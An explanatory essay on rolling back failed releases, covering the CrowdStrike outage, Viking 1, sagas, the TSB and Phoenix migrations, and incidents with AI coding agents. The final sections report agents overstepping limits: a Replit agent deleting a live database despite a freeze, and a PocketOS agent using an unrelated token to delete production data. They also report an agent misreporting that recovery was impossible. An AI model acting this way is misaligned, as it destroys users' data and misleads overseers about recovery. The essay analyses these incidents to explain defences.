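The security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update 78 minutes after releasing it, but its customers needed days to recover. Its product, Falcon, protects companies' computers against attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel and loads early in start-up to catch malware that also starts early. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files of detection rules so it can respond to new threats without changing the program.

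CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a new type of rule introduced that February. The definition listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because the tests and the first four rules released accepted any value for input 21, so the program never tried to read it. On 19 July the company released a rule that required a particular value for input 21. The program tried to read the missing input, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking tool had approved the rule because it was built on the assumption that the program would supply 21 inputs.

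CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and reverted it at 05:27, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Computers that came online after that were safe. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update had by then affected about 8.5 million Windows devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to large organisations.

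The withdrawal replaced the file on CrowdStrike's servers, but the crashing computers still had the bad copy on their disks. Falcon had to be running, with a network connection, to fetch the good copy, and a computer that crashed soon after each start had only a few moments to download it. CrowdStrike advised customers to restart affected machines so they could try to download the replacement, preferably over a network cable, which connects faster than Wi-Fi. If the machine crashed again, somebody had to start it from a USB drive or repair it manually, and might need a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. TechSpot reported that many organisations had to repair every affected device by hand.

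Recovery was easier for cloud customers, who could detach a crashed server's disk, connect it to a healthy server, delete the file and put the disk back, or restore a snapshot from before 04:09. CrowdStrike added automated repair methods from 22 July. More than 97% of Falcon installations on Windows were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, a shortfall within the normal weekly variation.

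CrowdStrike released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. These precautions did not cover the rule files, which CrowdStrike regarded as configuration data, not code. The company has since begun releasing them in stages too, and given customers more control over when they receive them.

Falcon could perhaps have recovered without the network. CrowdStrike notes that a computer normally holds several versions of a rule file. If Falcon had counted failed starts, as the bootloader of a two-slot phone does, it might have gone back to an earlier file after the third crash.

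### Viking 1, November 1982

CrowdStrike's customers could physically reach their computers, but no one could reach NASA's Viking 1 lander when an update from Earth silenced it in 1982. The lander had been on Mars since July 1976 and was still sending back pictures and weather readings. *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983) gives the details.

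Three of the lander's four batteries were losing capacity, so engineers worked out a new way of charging them. They sent the new instructions on 19 November 1982, and the lander's next transmission never arrived. (NASA gives the date of the faulty command as 11 November on its mission page, but Mudgway wrote within months of the event at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, JPL, where engineers ran the recovery attempt.)

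The engineers first suspected that low voltage had tripped a switch. They then realised that they had written the new charging instructions over the memory that held the pointing data for the lander's main antenna, so the antenna was no longer following Earth. One of the lander's two receivers had already failed and the other was permanently connected to the main antenna, so the mistake affected incoming commands as well as outgoing signals.

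The engineers could not undo the change because the correction had to arrive through the antenna that the mistake had turned away. Otherwise, they would only have needed to resend the original pointing data, which had been good until 1994, or send something equivalent.

Engineers calculated where the antenna would point if the lander treated the battery figures as angles, and found that it would face Earth only by chance on particular days. They transmitted at 80 kilowatts, which should have been strong enough to reach the lander even with its antenna off target. Ground staff could enter at most 24 commands at a time by hand, and each took two minutes to load and check, so programmers adapted the command software to send 30 every 20 minutes. The engineers tried to restart the lander's computer, recharge the batteries, switch to the spare transmitter, and realign the antenna by driving it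 to its limits. None of this produced a signal, so nobody could establish whether the pointing was the only problem. The mission ended in March 1983.

In January 1982 engineers had programmed the lander to start transmitting by itself if it received no commands for about two months, in case its remaining receiver failed. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) announced that staff would listen for such a transmission on 5 May. But the program relied on the same antenna and pointing data, so it was no help against a mistake that damaged that data, and NASA never regained contact.

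### What a way back costs

The most direct protection is an untouched recovery image, a small, separate system that ordinary updates never overwrite and that can start the device when the main system can't. It takes up storage on every device, including the great majority that never need it. If the extra memory costs 50p per kettle, the shop pays £25,000 up front for a fleet of 50,000. Keeping two slots also takes extra storage, but phone makers have reduced the amount. The Android Open Source Project's *Virtual A/B overview* describes a method that fully duplicates only the partitions the bootloader needs and uses snapshots for the rest.

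After a few years, a recovery image will also contain known security holes. If it shares a rollback counter with the main system, its version may fall below the minimum, and the device will then refuse to boot it. Android lets manufacturers give the recovery partition its own counter. The recovery image still needs occasional updates, which are risky because there may be nothing to fall back on if one fails.

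Microsoft's *Point-in-time restore for Windows is generally available* (2026) announced a feature that restores a PC's operating system, programs and settings from restore points stored on the PC itself. It runs from the Windows recovery environment, a small separate system for repairs. The feature would suit a fault like CrowdStrike's, but it also reverts the user's files on the system disk, so any work done since the restore point is lost unless there is another copy. Microsoft left the feature off by default on devices managed by organisations until Windows 11 version 26H2.

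Another option is a second channel for delivering repairs when the normal one is down. Microsoft developed Quick Machine Recovery after the CrowdStrike outage. Microsoft's *Quick Machine Recovery in Windows* explains that a PC that repeatedly fails to start enters the recovery environment, connects to the internet and looks for a fix. Miller (2025), in *Windows Quick Machine Recovery Could Alleviate Future CrowdStrike-Style Outages*, notes that Microsoft has to publish the fix first and that the feature does not roll the PC back. According to Microsoft, it also works only over network cables and Wi-Fi networks with a shared password, which may exclude offices where each employee signs in to the Wi-Fi separately. Somebody has to maintain such a channel for every device in the fleet and secure it against attackers. As Viking 1 showed, the channel must not depend on anything that an ordinary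 update can change.

Delaying the increase in the anti-rollback counter needs no extra hardware, but it leaves every device open to downgrade attacks during the delay. The manufacturer also has to make sure that a device's fallback copy meets the new minimum before raising it. Otherwise the device won't boot if it has to use that copy, as could happen after the Pixel update.

Technicians can repair devices on Earth in person when everything else has failed, but each additional device adds labor. If a technician had needed 15 minutes for each of the 8.5 million computers in the CrowdStrike outage, the repairs would have taken about 2.1 million hours. The true figure was lower because some machines recovered after a restart or an automated repair.

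The cost comparison in the first section assumed that good tools make r, the labour of reverting, tiny. For devices that can't receive the old version, r is the number of stranded devices multiplied by the cost of repairing or replacing each one. In the first section's example, skipping the reading saved money only if a bad release cost less than £4,000. If a replacement kettle costs the shop £40, 100 dead kettles reach that limit. Releasing the firmware to 1% of the 50,000 kettles first would still put 500 of them at risk, or £20,000. The first group would have to be smaller than 100, and the shop would have to wait long enough to see whether those kettles failed. It would also have to count the kettles that stop checking in, because a dead kettle can't send an error report.

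## Commitments that outlive the code

Even if every machine accepts the old version and every stored record is sound, the kettle shop's customers still have their confirmation e-mails for £4 kettles, and the shop still has their money. The fifth premise is that somebody can withdraw such outside effects or compensate for them.

The operators may be able to withdraw a stranded commitment like this without harming anyone if nobody has relied on it yet. Once somebody has, they can at best compensate, for instance with a refund, and some losses cannot be made up at all.

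### Five effects compared

| Effect | Operators can withdraw it while | Afterwards they can | What may stay lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsent message | It waits in the queue | Send a correction | Whatever the reader did in between |
| Card charge | The bank is only holding the money | Refund it | Usually little |
| Executed trade | The exchange is willing to cancel it | Trade back at the current price | The difference in price |
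| Disclosed secret | Nobody has seen it | Change a password, or pay damages | The secrecy |
| Dismissed workforce | The notices have not gone out | Pay severance, or try to rehire | The people who have taken other jobs, and what they knew |

The boundaries are less sharp than they appear in the table. An e-mail that arrives at three in the morning has probably affected nobody by four, but the sender can't tell who has read it, so it is safest to treat sending as irreversible. A shop can release a hold on a customer's card, but until then the customer has less to spend and may have another payment refused. The decision to withdraw a trade can belong to somebody else, as it did when the exchange let most of Knight Capital's trades stand.

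Whether operators can undo the harm of leaking a secret depends on what the secret was for. If a faulty release prints passwords in a public log, the operators can change them, and the printed ones become useless. If it prints medical records, the operators can delete the log and compensate the patients, but anyone who read it still knows who is ill.

Whether money can make up for dismissing a workforce depends on whose loss we mean. Severance pay may fully compensate a payroll clerk who soon finds a better job, but it doesn't give the employer back someone who knew how the payroll worked.

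### Holding back what nobody can undo

The database paper *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) drew a similar distinction, dividing the actions within a transaction into unprotected, protected and real ones. The system need not undo an unprotected action, such as writing to a temporary file. It can and must undo a protected action, such as changing a database record, if the transaction fails. Nobody can undo a real action, such as handing out banknotes or moving an aircraft's wing flaps.

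Gray's rule is to defer real actions until the transaction commits. The system first logs the action, and carries it out only once the transaction can no longer fail. Gray illustrates the limits of a log with the myth of Theseus, who unrolled a ball of string on the way into the Labyrinth, killed the Minotaur, and followed the string back out. Following the string reversed his entry into the Labyrinth, but not the killing.

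Crash recovery follows a similar rule for output, described in the first section. A system sends no output until it can guarantee that it will never have to roll back to a point before sending it. Elnozahy and colleagues add that input needs similar care because a user may not type the same thing twice, so the system saves each incoming message before acting on it. They measure the overhead of these precautions by how long each message waits and how much the whole system slows down.

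This rule is meant for crashes, after which operators want to recover the state from which the output was sent, rather than for bad releases, after which they want to get away from that state. They can still adapt the method by holding output until somebody has had time to notice that the release is faulty.

Suppose the kettle shop holds each card charge and confirmation for 45 minutes. Wrong orders arrive at 300 an hour from ten o'clock, and the engineers restore the old version at eleven. The orders placed since 10:15 are still in the queue, so the shop can correct the price and ask those customers whether they still want a kettle. Only the first 75 have gone out. More generally, if a faulty release produces *a* outputs an hour, runs for *t* hours and the shop holds each output for *g* hours, the number that escape is

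a(t − g),

or none if g is at least as long as t.

The order page would have to say that the shop has received the order, not that it has accepted it, because acceptance is already a promise to the customer. Customers who ordered at the right price would also have to wait 45 minutes. Someone buying a kettle can tolerate that delay, but someone standing at a cash machine cannot. The delay would not have helped with the faulty account page that went unnoticed for nine days, because no shop can hold its parcels that long.

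### Sagas

Delay also fails when a job involves several dealings with other companies and each dealing has to finish before the next can start. Gray's example is a travel agent who books flights, a car and a hotel for one customer. The customer thinks of the trip as a single transaction, but the airline treats its part as a complete transaction that the agent cannot undo unilaterally. The agent has to request a cancellation, which is another transaction with its own terms. Gray proposed that each step should return the name and details of its compensating action, which the system would log in case it was needed.

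Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, developed this into a general method. They were trying to solve a problem of speed: a long transaction keeps hold of database resources and delays the many short ones behind it. A saga is a long transaction split into a sequence of shorter ones, T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ. Each commits as soon as it finishes, and other people's transactions can run in between. Each step Tᵢ has a compensation Cᵢ. The system guarantees that it will run either

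T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or, if the saga stops after step k,

T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁.

The compensations run in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one. For example, if a site books a room and then adds a cot to the booking, it should remove the cot before it cancels the room.

A saga offers a weaker guarantee than an ordinary transaction. As *A Reversible Perspective on Petri Nets and Event Structures* (2023) points out, a compensation reverses its step only "to the extent possible", and others may see the partial effects of a saga that later rolls back.

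### A booking that comes apart badly

Suppose a travel site sells a weekend away for £510. It reserves a hotel room, buys a flight, charges the customer's card and then tries to hire a car. No cars are left, so the site starts to undo the first three steps.

| Step | Action | Compensation | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Reserve a hotel room, £240 | Cancel, free until 18:00 | The site has not yet tried |
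| T₂ | Buy a flight, £180 | Cancel within 24 hours for £150 back | The airline's computer does not answer |
| T₃ | Charge the card, £510 | Refund £510 | The refund succeeds |
| T₄ | Hire a car, £90 | None needed | No cars available |

The refund, C₃, goes through. C₂ gets no reply, and the site can't tell whether the airline cancelled the ticket before the connection failed, so it has to try again. The request must carry the booking's reference number so that the airline can recognise a repeat and not pay twice. Programmers call such a request idempotent because sending it several times has the same effect as sending it once.

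Meanwhile it is half past five. If the site cancels in strict reverse order, it must wait for the airline before it cancels the hotel, and it may owe £240 for an empty room. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for software designers, doesn't require compensations to run in exact reverse order, and it allows some to run in parallel. The site therefore cancels the room at once, since the flight doesn't depend on it.

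The airline's computer still hasn't responded after the last retry, so the program alerts an employee. Gray anticipated this too, and suggested that a compensation could, as a last resort, send a human the message "Help, I can't handle this". By the time the employee reaches the airline, the 24 hours have passed. The customer has a refund and no hotel booking, but still has a valid ticket that the site paid for and cannot return. The site has lost £180, instead of the £30 it would have lost if C₂ had worked.

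A different order would have avoided most of this. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* divides steps into compensable ones, a pivot, which is the point of no return, and retryable ones that follow it and must eventually succeed. The site could have placed a hold on the card, reserved the room and the car, both free to cancel, and only then bought the flight. If no car had been available, it would not have bought the flight. After buying the flight, it would only have needed to collect the held money and send the confirmation, and it could have retried both until they worked.

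The site also cancelled too quickly. According to Microsoft's guide, when one part of a trip fails, the customer may prefer a substitute to a cancellation. Somebody who can't have a car might happily take the train from the airport, and should get to choose.

Failed compensations become a staffing problem when a bad release affects many bookings. Suppose a release forces the site to cancel 1,000 trips, each trip needs three compensations, and each compensation has a 1% chance of failing. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails for a given trip is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, so staff will have to handle roughly 30 trips. If the airline's computer is down all afternoon, the failures won't be independent and the number could be far higher.

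### What compensation leaves different

Compensations don't restore the earlier situation even when they all succeed, because other people have acted in the meantime. Suppose a hotel has two rooms free. The travel site books one, another guest books the second, and then the site cancels. If the hotel's computer restored the number it had saved before the site's booking, it would show two free rooms, and the hotel would sell the other guest's room again. The compensation has to add one to the current number instead. Gray requires that undoing one transaction commute with the actions of the others, meaning that their order doesn't affect the result. Additions and subtractions meet this condition, but Gray did not know how far the technique would generalise.

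Cancelling a booking can restore the correct room count and still leave the hotel worse off. Suppose the hotel has only one room left when the site books it. An hour later a family asks for a room, hears that the hotel is full and goes elsewhere. Then the site cancels. The hotel has one free room again, but without the booking the family would have taken it and paid. Nobody recorded the family's enquiry, so there is nothing in the database to compensate.

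A compensation also leaves a record, which can be an advantage. Accountants correct a mistaken entry by adding another rather than erasing the first, so the books show both. A customer who finds a charge and a refund on the same statement can see what happened more easily than if the charge had vanished.

### Keeping the means to compensate

Programmers usually write the compensations into the same program as the forward steps. In *AtomicFaaS*, Heisterberg, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They adapted a trip-booking program that runs on a cloud service, added a payment and a confirmation e-mail, and made simulated outside services fail one at a time. In some runs the service refused the request, and in others the researchers killed the program mid-call.

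After a refusal, the hand-written saga undid everything except an e-mail it had already sent. When the program was killed, the saga undid nothing, because its compensation code stopped running too. Adding the compensations lengthened the program from 56 lines to 93.

Heisterberg and colleagues moved the job of reversing calls out of the program. A separate component writes each outgoing call to a log before passing it on. If the program fails or dies, another component works backwards through the log, using a shared catalogue to look up how to reverse each call. It sends messages that can wait, such as the confirmation, only after the program has finished successfully. In every test, nothing remained of the failed booking. Logging added about a millisecond per call, but on a busy machine with fast outside services, it cut the sustainable load from 500 bookings a second to 300. The tests used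 stand-ins for the airline and the hotel, so they provide little evidence of how often a real company would refuse a cancellation. Developers of systems for AI agents have also begun to use compensations.

A saga built this way compensates only when a step fails, so it would not have reversed the orders from the kettle shop's faulty release. Every order at £4 went through, and the saga would have recorded each as a success. When a job succeeds, AtomicFaaS also sends the deferred e-mails and clears the log entries it would need to reverse the job. To undo a release that ran without errors but did the wrong thing, operators have to keep the compensation records long after each job ends. Microsoft's design keeps them because it also has to serve customers who cancel a completed booking. Even so, operators can't tell from the records which completed jobs were wrong.

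### TSB, 2018

A booking site can list the steps it may need to compensate, but in two large public failures, the commitments that prevented a return were a contract notice and a reduction in staff, which would not appear in a log of software actions. The organisations had little or nothing to roll back to by the time the problems were clear, and neither case involved a failed rollback attempt.

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, had once belonged to Lloyds Banking Group and still ran on Lloyds' computers. Its contract let it stay on them until 2024, but it could leave earlier by moving to another system or through a "carve-out", in which another company would run a copy of the Lloyds system for it. An outside assessment in 2014 recommended the carve-out. But the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and expected to save about £160 million a year by moving it to a version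 of Sabadell's system.

The way back closed in stages, which the PRA set out when it fined TSB in December 2022.

| Date | What TSB did | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | The board favoured the move but kept the right to a carve-out | Stay until 2024, take a copy, or move |
| 10 April 2018 | The board approved formal notice to Lloyds | Use the Lloyds system for a limited time, with no carve-out |
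| 20–22 April 2018 | TSB moved its data over a weekend | Return only within a very short window |
| After the weekend | Lloyds' system was no longer a practical option | Repair the new system |

The data arrived safely, but the new system's configuration, capacity and code were faulty. Online, telephone and mobile banking failed, and all 550 branches were affected. TSB improved some online services considerably within three days, but did not return to normal service until 10 December.

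TSB's directors had known the move was one-way. In December 2015 they agreed that they must not give up the carve-out and then find the new system unworkable, "leaving the bank in a position without an IT infrastructure". TSB had moved some functions in advance, but chose to move customers in a single weekend because it judged that moving them in batches would be costly and difficult, and that people with several products might no longer see them all in one place.

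The PRA criticised TSB's preparation. TSB set its timetable by working backwards from a target date. The new system had two data centres that were meant to run together, but TSB's technology staff accepted a proposal to test only one, without recording the decision or telling the board. After the move, faults in the joint arrangement broke customers' online sessions. The last tests ended the day before the board met to give its approval. Some assurances that suppliers were ready turned out to be statements of what they expected to do.

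Because a return would be "largely impossible", the PRA also expected TSB to make sure Sabadell's technology company could handle a serious incident. TSB had not rehearsed an incident on the scale of the one that followed. The PRA fined TSB £18.9 million, after a discount for settling early.

Nobody can justify a step like this by saying it can be reverted, and everyone involved could have known that in advance. The case for taking the step had to rest on testing and on a plan for repairing the new system while customers were using it.

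### Phoenix, 2016

Canada's federal government gave up the option of rollback more gradually. In 2009 it began replacing the 40-year-old system that paid its 290,000 employees. It wanted to save about $70 million a year, mostly by employing fewer pay advisors, who process pay and correct errors. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the plan eliminated about 1,200 of these jobs across the government and created 550 posts, including 460 for advisors, at a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick.

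The government centralised this work between 2012 and early 2016, before the new software, Phoenix, was running. Many experienced advisors did not move to Miramichi. Their replacements could each handle about 150 employees' files, compared with 184 per advisor before, so the centre could handle only 69,000 of the 92,000 files it already had. The department in charge expected Phoenix to more than double the advisors' productivity and planned to send the centre another 92,000 files.

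The department cancelled a pilot in June 2015 because Phoenix had serious defects and there was no time to reschedule. It finished its contingency plan less than two weeks before the 24 February 2016 launch and never tested it. In all but one of the plan's scenarios, Phoenix would keep running while staff solved the problem, but the plan did not explain how they would solve it.

On 11 February the consulting firm Gartner recommended starting with a few departments that had simpler pay, and running the old system in parallel in case anything went wrong. The executives responsible for Phoenix did not consider the advice before the launch. By then it would have been hard to follow, because running both systems meant more work for pay advisors, who were already in short supply. In January the department had told senior officials that it lacked the money and the pay advisors to keep the old system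 going while waiting for Phoenix.

The project had one more chance to limit the damage, because only 34 departments and agencies moved in February and 67 were still on the old system. The Auditor General later calculated that about 30% of employees had errors in the pay issued on 6 April. The other 67 moved on 21 April as planned. The project's executives had earlier shortened the gap between the two groups from seven months to two to save time and money, which left little opportunity to learn from the first group.

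Keeping the old jobs for another year would have cost up to $70 million in postponed savings, plus the expense of running the old software. That is a lot of money for a rollback option the government might never have used, but by 2018 Phoenix had cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. Restoring the old software would not have solved everything, because the earlier centralisation was already increasing the backlog of requests.

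The government still had a backlog of 233,653 pay transactions at 30 September 2025, affecting 133,619 employees, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026). Of these, 155,217 were more than a year old, and about 7% were more than six years old. The backlog had fallen from a peak of 447,080, reached some time after April 2023.

Dayforce is to replace Phoenix, at a preliminary estimated cost of more than $4.2 billion. In January 2026 the department shortened the transition schedule by about three years, partly to avoid the cost and complexity of running two pay systems at once. The Auditor General warned that if the department does not clear the backlog first, the old errors could carry over into Dayforce.

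## When a coding agent damages a live system

TSB and the Canadian government took months to give up their ability to roll back, through decisions people made in meetings. A coding agent can remove that ability in seconds with a single command. The sixth premise is that whatever needs undoing cannot reach the means of undoing it, and that reports about those means are true. An incident at Replit in 2025 tests whether such reports are true, and one at PocketOS in 2026 mainly tests whether the means are out of reach.

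### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells a service that runs web applications and lets users build them by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app this way. The agent then deleted the live database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

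Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze was only text in a conversation, so the agent kept its access to the database. The app also used the same database for development and live data, which SaaStr had not expected.

The agent then misinformed Lemkin about recovery. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his post of 19 July, in which he wrote that the agent had called a rollback impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked.

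Replit's public documentation already had the right answer. The Stack quotes the quick-start guide of the time, which said a rollback discards later changes, including "any database changes", and criticises Lemkin for not reading it. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback. Lemkin did not publish the full sequence of prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether the agent checked anything before it answered.

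A statement is evidence only if it would probably have been different had the facts been different. We can put this as a ratio:

P(agent writes "impossible" | rollback would fail) ÷ P(agent writes "impossible" | rollback would work).

If the agent had neither read the documentation nor tried a restore, it was about as likely to make the claim whether or not recovery was possible. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the claim should not have changed anybody's estimate of the chance of recovery. Lemkin came to a similar view, saying in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) that the right response would have been to challenge the claim.

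The agent's apology deserves the same caution. The agent wrote that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty, and many news reports repeated this as an explanation. But an agent can write this without any record of what caused the deletion. A log of the commands it ran would be much better evidence.

A false report that recovery is impossible may lead a user to give up on good data, but a false report of success could be worse because nobody would keep looking. The Register reports that the agent had also filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. After the GitLab outage, the obvious check on a backup was to restore it and count the rows, but that count would include invented rows. If an agent can write to the database, its user should also compare some restored records with a source outside the database, such as payment receipts.

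Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said the company had backups and a one-click restore. Within days Replit began to separate development databases from live ones. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes this feature as in beta at the time. Replit also gave the agent access to the documentation and announced a mode that would let users plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a real freeze.

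### A rollback whose scope keeps changing

Separating the databases also changed what a rollback restores. In July 2025, a rollback could restore Lemkin's live data because that data was in the development database. According to Replit's documentation in mid-2026, rollbacks left the database unchanged unless the user ticked a box, and even then restored only the development copy. As of December 2026, a checkpoint rollback restores the development database along with the code, but Replit states that it "never touches your production database".

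By default, users can restore the production database to any second in the past seven days. Before deciding, they can open a read-only view of the data at an earlier moment, which is an easy way to test a claim that the data is gone. The restore is one-way, because afterwards a user can choose a still earlier moment but not a later one. Restoring the data does not change the code, so a user who wants both at the same moment has to restore the database, roll back to the matching checkpoint and publish again.

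According to Replit, the agent can no longer modify the production database and can only read an up-to-date copy. But the agent can still drop a column in development, and Replit applies the same change to the live database when the user publishes. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try the app on a migrated copy, and waits for approval. The design is sensible, but it depends on the user reading the warnings. For instance, if the agent renamed a column, the user has to confirm that it was a rename, or Replit drops the old column's data.

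### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Crane, describes how the company lost its database. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday 24 April 2026.

An agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it came across credentials that did not match. To fix this, it set out to delete a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It found an access token in a file unrelated to the task and used it to send Railway one request, which deleted the production volume in nine seconds.

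Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know it could delete anything. Railway's backups of the volume also seemed to be gone, since its documentation warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The most recent other copy Crane could find was three months old.

PocketOS restored that copy. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from card payments, calendars and e-mails. Some newer clients no longer existed in PocketOS's database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not say whether it could recover the data.

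Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, that the company recovered the database and the customer had all its data back. Railway probably used the "disaster backups" it keeps off site in case a data centre fails, which are separate from the backups customers control, although the post does not name the copy used. The agent's request had also made the backups look unavailable on Railway's screens, so Crane also received a false report about recovery, from an ordinary dashboard instead of an agent.

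The recovered data presumably ended on Friday afternoon, and the rental firms had been entering new bookings into the old copy since then. If so, somebody had to merge the new bookings with the recovered data, much as GitHub had to merge records after its 2018 outage.

### Agent, token or host

Crane blames both Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and the agent had instructions not to run them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it said it had broken, which Crane presents as a written confession. But the rule it quoted about destructive actions concerned commands in Git, the version-control program, and the deletion was a web request to Railway. The rule could be read broadly enough to cover the deletion, but an instruction that depends on such a reading protects a database poorly.

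Crane's main complaint about Railway is that its tokens gave full access to everything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offered tokens limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment, but admits that the process steered users towards the broadest. A token limited to staging should have failed on a production volume. But Crane needed a token for domains, and if those belonged to the live site, the token would have needed access to production. Crane wanted limits on both where a token's holder could act and what the holder could do there. Railway's project tokens set the first limit, but nothing in Abdelwahab's description suggests that they set the second.

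Railway places more emphasis on the agent's role. According to Abdelwahab, a human knows that production and staging are different, and stops to ask for help after a mistake. GitLab's engineer stopped quickly in 2017, but only after running a deletion on the wrong server. People also mistake one machine for another, so a host has to plan for that error whether a person or an agent makes it.

The clearest fault was that deletion requests sent directly to Railway's API took effect without the 48-hour delay that applied in its web dashboard, where customers could undo a volume's deletion during that time. An earlier post by Abdelwahab had described the program that marks volumes for deletion and schedules their removal. Railway has since extended the delay to API requests and to backups. Tom's Hardware reads Railway's post about the incident as admitting some responsibility.

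A more careful agent, a narrower token or a delay would each have prevented the loss, so looking for a single culprit makes little sense. The narrower token and the delay are more dependable, because they work however badly the agent behaves and their owners can test them in advance by trying to delete something unimportant.

A backup can also survive an agent's mistake and still be incomplete. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 confused a live database with a test one and destroyed it, and the backups saved only part of the data. A backup kept away from the agent can still be out of date. If the kettle shop takes 400 orders a day, spread evenly around the clock, and an agent deletes its database at four in the afternoon, a backup from midnight will be missing about 267 orders.

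### What a checkpoint restores

Most developers who use agents can turn to the checkpoints built into their tools before they need a backup. Most of these checkpoints cover only files, and some cover only files that the agent changed in a particular way, although the name suggests a saved copy of everything.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, makes a checkpoint at every user prompt. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, checkpoints track only changes made with the agent's own editing tools, so rewinding to one doesn't undo changes the agent made with shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). The Claude Code documentation adds that a rewind usually misses edits by subagents, helpers that handle parts of a job for the agent. Claude Code keeps snapshots for the latest 100 checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them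 after about 30 days.

In the code editor VS Code, restoring a checkpoint reverts the affected project files and removes the conversation after that point. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* warns that restoring a checkpoint does not reverse terminal commands, deployments or changes to outside services. Cursor's 2025 documentation describes local snapshots of the agent's code changes and advises using Git for permanent history. None of these would have helped PocketOS, because its data was on Railway's machines.

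Cline's snapshots, mentioned in the first section, go further because Cline also takes them after shell commands and includes files that Git does not track. So it can undo a careless shell command within the project, but it can't restore a remote database either.

It can be hard to find out what a rewind covers. GitHub's documentation for Copilot CLI, its command-line agent, says that a rewind restores only the files Copilot changed and leaves the user's later edits alone. But a warning on the same page says that a rewind restores the whole workspace, reverses manual edits and shell commands, and deletes new files. The warning looks like a leftover from an older version, but readers may still disagree about whether a rewind undoes shell commands. The safest way to find out is to try it on a scratch project.

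Checkpoints also have size limits. Copilot skips files over 10 MB, and if more than 500 files change in one turn, it captures none of that turn's changes. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that rate, an agent would pass Copilot's 500-file limit in little more than a second, before anyone could read the command and stop it.

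Cursor stores its checkpoints, which are snapshots of the project, on the developer's machine, where the agent also runs. An agent that can run any command with the developer's permissions can presumably delete them. A copy of the project on another server avoids this problem if the agent can add to it but not erase it.

### Six actions and one rewind

Suppose an engineer at the kettle shop gives an agent broad permissions and asks it to add gift wrapping to the checkout. The agent takes six actions in response to this one prompt.

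| Action | Does a rewind in Claude Code undo it? | Does a restore in Cline? | What else might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Edits the checkout page with its editing tool | Yes | Yes | Git |
| 2. Runs a shell command that rewords 40 page templates | No | Yes | Git, if it holds the old templates |
| 3. Runs a shell command that deletes a project folder of product photos, which Git does not track | No | Yes | A backup of the laptop |
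| 4. Drops the delivery notes column from the live database | No | No | A database backup |
| 5. Deploys the new code to the live site | No | No | Deploying the old code |
| 6. E-mails 300 customers about gift wrapping | No | No | A second e-mail |

A rewind in Claude Code undoes one of the six actions, and a restore in Cline undoes three. If the engineer rewinds Claude Code, the checkout page on the laptop returns to its old text, so the rewind appears to have worked. But the 40 templates keep their new wording, the photos are still missing, and customers are still using the new version on the live site. If the engineer then deploys the files on the laptop, the old checkout page will query the database for delivery notes and fail.

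Rewinding the conversation can make this worse. If the tool removes every message after the chosen point, the agent's context no longer contains the command that dropped the column, so the agent may write code that uses the missing column. Claude Code can restore the files and keep the conversation, which is safer after a session with outside effects. Either way, the engineer should save the list of commands before rewinding, because it records actions 2 to 6, which need separate repairs.

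The engineer should first stop any e-mails still waiting to go out, then restore the column, and only then deploy the old code. To avoid losing orders that arrived after the backup was made, the engineer can copy only the delivery notes from it, as the shop did with its damaged addresses.

### Keeping recovery out of the agent's reach

Actions 4 to 6 were possible only because the agent had credentials for the live database, the hosting service and the mailing system. The most direct defence is to withhold them, as Replit now does for its databases. Railway offers a connection for agents that uses short-lived tokens, covers only the projects the user selects and provides a fixed set of tools. An agent that can also run shell commands can ignore those tools and look for another token, which is how the PocketOS agent got in, so Abdelwahab's claim that with them "it’s not possible for an agent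 to go rogue" is too strong. Developers can search their laptops for forgotten tokens in an afternoon, and they have to keep live credentials somewhere the agent can't read, such as a separate machine or a store that opens only during deployment.

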